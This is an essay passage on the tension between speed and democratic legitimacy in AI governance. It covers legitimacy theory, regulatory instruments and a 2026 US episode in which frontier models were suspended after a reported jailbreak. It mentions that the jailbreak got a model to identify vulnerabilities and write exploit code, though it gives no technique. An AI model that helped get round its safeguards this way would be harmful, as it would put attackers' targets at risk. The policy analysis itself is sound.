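# Speed versus democratic legitimacy in urgent AI governance

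## What speed and democratic legitimacy mean in AI governance

A government that wants to regulate artificial intelligence often cannot act both quickly and with broad consent. The conflict is sharpest over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Suppose officials believe that a developer will, within months, finish a model that could help users break into power grids or make biological weapons. A new law might take two years, while a president or minister could sign an order this week. The order might stop the model in time, but almost nobody outside the government would have had a say in it, and the officials might be wrong about the danger.

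The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls part of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves the public exposed to those risks. Better evidence would ease this dilemma, but it would not settle the question of legitimacy, which is who gets to decide and on whose behalf.

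### Legitimacy and its three kinds

A rule has democratic legitimacy when citizens have reason to accept it because of how the government authorised, made and justified it. In an older, purely descriptive sense, used by the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if the people living under it believed in it. Many philosophers instead mean that a regime's power is justified, which it may not be even if its people believe in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both uses, along with a middle position from the political theorist David Beetham, for whom power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. On Beetham's view, judging whether power is legitimate requires finding out what citizens value, but an opinion poll alone can't settle the question.

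Legality differs from legitimacy. A rule is legal if whoever issued it had the power to do so, even if nobody outside the process can assess it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives an example from criminal courts. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing, with restrictions, although trade secrecy kept the court from verifying how the program worked. Rost judges each arrangement by whether it offers public reasons that the people bound by it could reasonably accept, and rates the legitimacy of such tools as "strained" on that test. The rating is one analyst's judgement, but it points to a real gap, since the practice is lawful even though defendants cannot find out why they received their scores.

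Popularity is also different from democratic legitimacy. Most people may like a rule that nobody consulted them about, and an elected parliament can pass a tax that most people dislike but accept they have to pay.

That last case is roughly why governments should care about legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf treats legitimacy as whatever makes people comply with a policy that goes against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid complying. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that without it, a government is either ineffective or has to become a police state. The need for legitimacy also grows with the stakes. An order to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on is a much greater burden than a rule about how to document a training run, so it needs much stronger arguments behind it. This is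 a problem for emergency measures, which tend to be the most intrusive and to come with the least process.

Scharpf names two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' say in a decision ("government by the people"), and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problems citizens share ("government for the people"). The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third, throughput legitimacy. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) defines it by the quality of the process between input and output: whether officials answer for their decisions, citizens can get information, organised groups can get a hearing, and the process works efficiently.

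The AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024, illustrates all of them:

- **Input:** elected members of the European Parliament voted for the Act, as did ministers from elected national governments.
- **Output:** the Act requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems. Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, credits it with improving safety and reliability.
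- **Throughput:** a company that follows the official technical standards gets a presumption that it complies with the law, so the standards settle much of what the law means in practice. Industry and technical experts dominate the bodies that write them, and civil-society groups take part unevenly, often depending on what they can afford.

Unver counts the narrow participation in standard-setting as a weakness of input legitimacy. By Schmidt's definitions it is mostly a weakness of throughput legitimacy, though Schmidt concedes that the boundary between the two is unclear when outside groups help make the decisions.

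The important question for urgent measures is whether one kind can stand in for another. Scharpf thinks no kind fully substitutes for the rest. Schmidt (2024), in *Power and Legitimacy During Emergency Politics*, takes up a more permissive principle for crises: good results may make up for lost input and throughput, provided the loss lasts only as long as the emergency. Throughput doesn't trade so neatly. Good procedure can't rescue a policy that fails or that citizens had no voice in, while bad procedure can discredit a policy that was fine on both counts, according to Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*

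The legitimacy of a fast measure on AI therefore depends mostly on its results, which are probably harder to demonstrate than in other emergencies. If a government successfully blocks a dangerous model, the public sees a cancelled product and no disaster, just as it would if the model had been harmless.

### The ladder of instruments

The table ranks governments' main instruments from fastest to slowest. This is also roughly the order from the narrowest consent to the broadest. Where countries differ, the table gives the American details.

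| Instrument | What it requires | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Private directive | An existing law that lets officials give orders to a particular company | One department |
| Executive order | A presidential signature, resting on the constitution or a statute | The president |
| Agency rule | A power that a statute gives the agency, a published draft and time for public comment | The agency, after hearing whoever responds |
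| Statute | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto | Elected representatives |
| Treaty | A bargain between governments, then ratification at home | Several states and, usually, their legislatures |

The top rung is very fast. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to two models, and the company switched both off for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter binds at once because it skips the public comment stage. Such a letter can also score very low on throughput. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

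Executive orders are public, but the US Constitution doesn't mention them and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes the authority to issue them as an accepted, inherent part of the presidency. A valid order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court undoes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

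However, executive orders are often limited in what they can do. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, found that the executive could create inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own authority, but public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue required the state legislature. The study concludes that officials favoured measures they could adopt quickly and the public could see, while binding remedies lagged. The federal order of June 2026 fits this pattern. It set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports.

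A letter could do more than a presidential order because Congress had already passed a law that officials could plausibly invoke, most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Fast measures nearly always rely on consent that a legislature gave earlier, with other problems in mind. Much of the argument about any particular fast measure is about how far that consent extends.

The ranking by consent is only rough. Unelected officials write agency rules, and the public gets a hearing but no vote, whereas a president who signs an order alone has at least won an election. The gaps between the instruments also vary by country. Scharpf argues that each safeguard against abuse adds another actor who can block a decision, which reduces the capacity to act. A statute can therefore be fairly quick in Britain, which has few such actors, and very slow in Germany, which has many.

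Mistakes in treaties are also hard to fix, because changing a treaty takes the same broad consent that gives it weight. Every national parliament had to ratify the EU's founding treaties, and some countries also held referendums. Changing those treaties requires the same unanimity.

### Executive speed and delegation to experts

Critics of fast government often object to two separate things at once: executive speed, where a few officials decide quickly, and delegation, where a legislature hands decisions to specialists. The objection to a fast executive is that it may act arbitrarily, punish a company it dislikes, or keep the power after the danger has passed. The objection to delegating to a standards committee is that experts decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, without voters taking part. Unver makes this case against the AI Act's reliance on standards.

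Scharpf's account includes the usual defence of delegating to an independent agency, which is that legislation sets the agency's purposes and the means it may use, and a later majority can reverse its choices or end its independence. A minister who acts alone under a broad old power may have no equivalent mandate.

Delegation isn't reliably fast, either. The European Commission formally requested the AI Act's technical standards in May 2023, and work on several core ones stretched into 2026. A body with staff and standing authority might be faster. Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay from Oxford's school of government, proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and that permanent expert bodies make rapid technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. That would answer some of the objection to experts, but only if the limits are specific enough to settle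 the political questions. A limit as vague as "prevent unacceptable risk" would leave those questions to the experts.

### Timelines and the cost of waiting

Timelines are beliefs about how soon AI of a given power will exist, and short timelines mean a few years or less. The shorter the timeline, the greater the risk that a slow process will finish too late. As a simplified example, suppose a law takes two years, an order takes one month, and a dangerous model is equally likely to appear in any month, given that it hasn't appeared yet. If the median forecast for its arrival is two years away, the model has a 50% chance of appearing before the law is in place and about a 3% chance of appearing before the order is. If the median is ten years away, the chances are about 13% and under 1%. Choosing the order over the law therefore adds a lot of protection in the first case and fairly little in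 the second.

The calculation leaves out how often officials are wrong about the danger and how much harm a mistaken order does. People who agree on timelines can still disagree about both.

They also disagree about timelines. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They reported that over the preceding year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. Even at that rate, a bill that spends two years in committee may well describe systems that nobody uses any more.

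Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, a definition that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws from earlier work. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) suggests that the problem most affects slower, more participatory governance. The study used a Policy Delphi, a survey method designed to bring out disagreement among experts about policy. The experts strongly supported citizen participation and international governance of AI, but rated both among the least probable outcomes if the technology moved fast. The study interprets this as a real barrier to democratic oversight. However, the ratings are evidence of what experts expect, and such expectations can be self-fulfilling if officials share them and never try to achieve either outcome.

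### The Collingridge dilemma

Delay also hurts regulators in a way that doesn't depend on any forecast of dangerous AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that society can still control a technology early in its life but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the full passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

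The dilemma begins with ignorance of a technology's effects, but later the obstacles to controlling it are as much political as technical. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment of AI in critical infrastructure makes this worse, because the harm may come to light only after the system is in place. A government that has years before a dangerous model arrives can therefore still lose its chance to act, because hospitals and banks may come to depend on the model's predecessors sooner than that.

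Collingridge thought there were ways round the dilemma, and Genus and Stirling criticise how people tend to cite him as if it were his whole argument. He proposed favouring technologies and decisions that are corrigible, meaning that society can detect and correct errors in them without great expense. He also proposed keeping several options open, managing entrenchment before it sets in, and making experts less dogmatic.

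Corrigibility, or how easily something can be corrected, is a useful standard for rules as well as for machines. Bengio and colleagues worried that acting too early would entrench ineffective interventions, which is the Collingridge problem applied to regulation instead of technology. A measure is less dangerous to adopt before its effects are known if it expires or a legislature can easily amend it. The technology itself can't always be corrected, because although a government can lift a mistaken ban, no one can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, once outsiders have copied them.

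Some people want governments to act first, using the powers they already have as soon as they see a serious danger and seeking wider consent afterwards. Others want to deliberate first, with legislatures and the public examining the evidence before any binding rule takes effect, because they expect rushed rules to be worse, easier to abuse and harder to defend. A third position is to authorise emergency action in advance, with a legislature deciding in calmer times what the executive may do, on what evidence and for how long. Rozenshtein similarly wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for switching frontier models off.

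## How the US executive controlled AI releases in 2026

The fullest trial of the act-first approach so far took place in the United States in the summer of 2026, when the executive branch began deciding which frontier models companies could release, and to whom. Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Officials relied on an executive order, an export statute and informal requests.

### The June executive order

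The sequence began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had breakthrough hacking abilities. The announcement prompted work on an executive order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Anthropic was involved almost from the start. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it began working with officials on the approach ten weeks before the end of June.

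Other technology companies also influenced the order. President Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its release to outside partners, and the final order reduced this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

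*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published, directs officials to set up a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose the partners. Taking part is voluntary, and a separate clause bans mandatory licensing.

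The 30 days cover only the wait before trusted partners get the model. The order sets no date for releasing it to anyone else, including the public. Heath's essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published in Just Security before the June 12 letter, points out this gap and concludes that a model could stay with the government and a few favoured firms indefinitely.

### The June 12 letter

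Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the signing. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to general use, while only a small group of partners working on cyber defence got Mythos. At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

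This was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The order took effect before Anthropic could respond, and the letter gave the company no specific reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic reported that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

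Officials gave a different account of the lack of warning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one who told Axios that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models" and failed. Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions such a request. If the administration made one, the date matters because it determines whether Anthropic had weeks to consider a pause or only a day or two.

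Other departments did not check the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. But Commerce can impose a licence requirement without their formal sign-off, even when, as in this case, the requirement takes a product away from every customer.

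The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days of restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in its models, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious use.

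### GPT-5.6 and the withheld framework

By this time, OpenAI was negotiating over its own launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. If that's correct, any request to Anthropic came after June 9, and the company would have had at most three days to agree to it.

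OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it saw this as the quickest route to a wide release, but it objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to another Axios report that Conner cites.

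OpenAI received a request, not an order. A request ranks below even the private directive among the executive's instruments because it needs no legal power, yet this one delayed the general release of a flagship product by at least 12 days. It probably worked so well because the Anthropic letter had been sent only two weeks earlier.

The June order gave officials 60 days to design a regular process, and they met the August 1 deadline. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some of it leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials from several offices would take part in the 30-day review, and only some government employees could use a model during that time, in a high-security environment that logged their access.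 Participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, can see the terms, but others can't, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's site.

Outsiders have had little success in getting the rest. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the documents, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

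### A justified response to a security risk?

The government has said little publicly about the reasons for the June 12 letter. Kessler testified that Commerce acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, as the body that would have assessed the model. He gave no findings in that answer.

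There is still a reasonable security case, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats such safeguards across the board. An official who learned during launch week that researchers had bypassed one of them might well want to pause and find out how extensive the weakness was.

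Anthropic says the jailbreak was limited. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If those results are right, the government cut foreigners off from Fable over something they could already do with a Chinese model. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and a narrow jailbreak may be an early sign of a wider one. But the government didn't publish any findings to counter the company's, so outsiders have only the government's assurance to weigh against Anthropic's detailed evidence.

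### Retaliation against Anthropic?

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. In February the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk, following a dispute over a contract for AI services on classified systems. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, concluded that the administration's priorities had moved to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", a remark in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, couldn't tell whether the move was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", as the law firm Steptoe quotes him. (Ball has an interest to declare here as well. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* covers his move to Anthropic's main rival.)

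The government held back a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI two weeks later for the same stated reason, which is evidence that retaliation wasn't the whole explanation for its treatment of Anthropic. Retaliation could still have played a part. OpenAI got a request and a chance to negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic got a binding order that cut off all its customers on a Friday evening. That difference has an innocent explanation if Anthropic had already refused a polite request, but it looks much worse otherwise. Judging it therefore depends largely on private conversations that the two sides describe differently.

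### Licensing without rules?

Critics who call the outcome "de facto licensing" object to the power it left the president with, whatever the motive for the action. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. In this view, no single step created a licensing regime, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart. No such case is known, but it isn't clear which published rule would prevent one.

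A licence normally comes with criteria that applicants can read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements in June. Although the publication Transformer thinks government oversight of truly dangerous models is probably necessary, it similarly called the June decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

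Officials' own statements support the licensing reading better than anything the critics produced. When the controls ended, Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). At the July hearing, a Democratic congressman doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A voluntary scheme can work like a requirement if everyone involved knows what happened to the last company that went ahead without approval.

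The order also has defenders. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* presents it as a standard version of existing company practices, such as OpenAI's programme for giving cyber defenders early access. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the classified benchmark as a useful foundation but argues that the scheme should have had legal force. Both points are fair to the June 2 text, but they are harder to apply to the following four weeks, when the government used compulsion in one case and, at least implicitly, the prospect of it in the other.

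Heath had made a slightly different prediction, that the leading firms would cooperate willingly because a circle of trusted partners would protect them from competitors and let them borrow the state's authority. The August framework fits this fairly well, since only participants can read it. The events of June fit less well, because two of the leading firms lost sales and objected in public, and Anthropic called for a statutory process to replace the treatment it had just received. Heath also expected the courts to obstruct any permit scheme without a statutory basis. Commerce avoided that problem because it used a law that Congress had written for other purposes, and the company it targeted chose to comply.

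### Input, throughput and output

The three measures differ in how badly they score on each kind of legitimacy, so the table takes them separately. The ratings are judgements.

| Measure | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order and August framework | Weak. An elected president signed the order, and companies helped to shape it. | Mixed. The order is public, but the tests and the framework are secret. | Unknown. |
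| June 12 letter | Weak. Congress had authorised export controls, but not with chatbots in mind. | Very weak. Anthropic got no notice and no specific reasons. | Disputed. One jailbreak closed, at the cost of an 18-day shutdown. |
| GPT-5.6 request | Very weak. Officials invoked no law. | Weak. The reasons came out through an anonymous source. | Unknown. The government gained extra time for testing. |

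The administration's best claim to input legitimacy is that voters chose the president, but Trump had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's AI order, which he said hindered innovation, so it's difficult to read that election as consent to government approval of new models. Making the matter one of national security left even fewer people with a say. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to AI models out of open politics.

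The process had some throughput legitimacy, because Kessler had to answer questions in Congress. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self also questioned the bureau's approach. The questioning came more than two weeks after the controls had ended, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic or its customers. Semafor carried the view that there "isn't a ball to hide yet", meaning that the government's methods for testing models are still rudimentary. If so, the framework's secrecy is less worrying as a sign of abuse, but it raises more doubt about how well officials can judge a model.

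The controls' legitimacy therefore depends mostly on output, which the permissive principle that Schmidt discusses allows only while the emergency lasts. The administration can cite a better classifier and closer cooperation with two leading developers. It can't show that it prevented an attack, and if Anthropic's tests are right, there was little to prevent. The principle's time limit is a bigger problem. The suspension ended in June, but the government kept approving releases in July, and in August it finished a secret framework for doing so regularly.

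### How fast the executive was

The letter arrived three days after Fable's launch, faster than any legislature could have acted. But the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and could have objected then, so part of the urgency came from starting late. With GPT-5.6, officials intervened before the release, and the interruption was shorter and much less disruptive.

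The executive was quick only at stopping a single company, and was much slower at writing rules that apply to everyone. The August framework came about four months after the April announcement, and arguments within the administration and with industry took up weeks of that time. A bill would very likely have taken longer. But the usual contrast between a fast executive and a slow legislature confuses stopping a company with writing general rules. If Congress had already set criteria and a procedure for suspending a model, an official applying them might have been nearly as fast as Lutnick was. No such procedure existed, so there is no direct evidence for this. A single suspension that ended after 18 days is also too little evidence to tell how long emergency measures usually last.

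The order was also unusually easy to enforce. Anthropic is an American company, it obeyed the order despite thinking it was mistaken, and it could withdraw Fable by cutting off access. If it had published the model's weights on June 9, outsiders would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the August framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. So the government's new process doesn't cover the models that are hardest to withdraw after release.

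## The case for acting before deliberation is complete

People who want governments to act first start from an imbalance between two kinds of mistake. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. Advanced AI may cause harm that nobody can reverse.
2. The harm may come before a legislature can pass a law to prevent it.
3. A government can undo a temporary restriction, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.
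4. So the government should restrict the dangerous activity now and seek consent afterwards.

Many people who accept the first three steps do not accept the fourth. They ask instead for a quick vote in Congress, or for plans that officials can activate later. Abraham Lincoln acted on all four. At the start of the American Civil War, with Congress out of session, he blockaded the southern coast, expanded the army and suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. In a later message to Congress, quoted in an article on the history site Bunk, he said he had acted "trusting, then as now, that Congress would readily ratify" the measures, which it did.

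### Losing the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a detailed version of the first premise. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments could still restrain AI in the future if they decided they had to. The paper doesn't attempt to prove that a disaster is coming.

The case for acting early depends largely on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find and monitor, but the finished model runs on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A government therefore has a much better chance of stopping the training than of controlling the model afterwards.

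Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken governments' hold on AI and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five involve a catastrophically dangerous model or one that can spread by itself. The other two are advances in method that let developers do more with less computing power. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a dangerous model that took 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. In either case, a limit on large training runs would catch very little by then.

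Barnett's argument is convincing about control but leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, concedes that the danger is hard to determine because much of it lies in what people can't predict. Barnett's argument still holds, since a government can lose an option before learning whether it needed it. But an option is worth less if the government is unlikely to use it, so uncertainty about the danger supports modest measures better than drastic ones. Barnett's recommendations, which include tracking chips and monitoring AI capabilities, are fairly modest and stop well short of a halt.

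### Progress faster than lawmaking

Most of the support for the second premise comes from the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

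Whether using AI to improve AI speeds up progress depends on the returns to research effort, a quantity called *r*. New ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but better AI systems also amount to a larger research workforce. If *r* is above 1, the growth of the workforce more than offsets the added difficulty and progress accelerates, while below 1 progress fades. Estimates from past AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI took over all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. If a bill then spent two years in a legislature, AI would advance in that time by roughly as much as it would in 20 years at today's pace.

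Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they don't know whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the loop. But the premise doesn't depend on the loop, only on the possibility that the harm comes first. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, notes in *The closing window for AI governance* that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. CFG also worries that the Act was premature and may have committed the EU to the wrong path, so the Act illustrates the risks of haste as well as delay.

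Because progress would move too fast for normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, rather than improvise. This is closer to authorising emergency action beforehand than to acting first and seeking approval afterwards.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a reason not to wait for better tools. People might use moderately capable AI to take over a country before anyone has AI good enough to help prevent it, and they would then own the more powerful systems that came later. The same work suggests that a temporary restriction, adopted before deliberation, can make room for it. Its example is an agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System until society has had time to think about how to govern space. Senator Bernie Sanders makes a similar case for his proposed moratorium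 on new data centres, which he writes "will give us time" (Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*).

### How easily can a government undo a restriction?

The third premise is the weakest. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models only partly supports it, because the letter was easy to withdraw but officials kept their new role in approving releases afterward.

The second premise also undermines the third, because the faster AI moves, the less a government can assume that lifting a restriction will put things back as they were. Suppose AI research is running at ten times today's pace, and an official halts one company's research for 18 days. The company loses about six months of progress at today's rate while its competitors carry on. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. They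 also think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a company may be able to do something similar with a lead over its competitors.

Barnett expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require limits on research, because better methods would otherwise keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Enforcement could mean tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. A legislature could repeal these measures, but dismantling an inspectorate would probably be harder than withdrawing a letter. Barnett also points out that the monitoring needed to slow or steer AI is largely the same as the monitoring needed to halt it, which he sees as a reason to build it early. A sceptic could reply that officials who get the system for a mild purpose would also have it available for more severe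 ones.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Chan and colleagues think rapid AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and lifting a pause wouldn't bring back the people who died waiting. Human extinction would still be far worse than any of these harms, but because the two mistakes differ mostly in severity, their probabilities matter a great deal. The premise that delay can be reversed holds up best for a short restriction on releasing a model that applies equally to every company with a comparable one.

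### Fast orders and fast laws

"Act now" can mean that an official should sign an order or that a legislature should move faster. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, but he was asking Congress to pass a bill. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one. The speech changed no law. Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It had been stuck in a Senate committee since September, and he plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

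Sanders's reasoning is close to the first three premises. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella (2026) reports that he allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He also compared AI companies to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would shut down. However, inspectors who close a restaurant use powers that a legislature has already given them, and in his example the customers are already ill. The comparison is therefore a good argument for giving officials the power to close businesses, but a weaker one for banning a technology because of harm that experts predict.

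Others who want speed also look to legislatures but disagree about which should act. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress, not the states, to act decisively now, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Many states would apparently prefer Congress to act, and ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports on their joint appeal in September.

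A hurried statute has a much better claim to consent than a hurried executive order because elected representatives vote on it in public, the opposition can speak against it, and it normally applies to everyone. Voters may still get less debate than they should. Even if Congress moved quickly, a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. A president can issue an order without waiting for Congress.

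Consent after the fact is also worth less than Lincoln's example suggests. A legislature can't freely refuse to ratify a war that has already begun. But a short restriction, such as the June controls, may end before the legislature asks about it, which leaves nothing to ratify.

### "Emergency Powers for Good"

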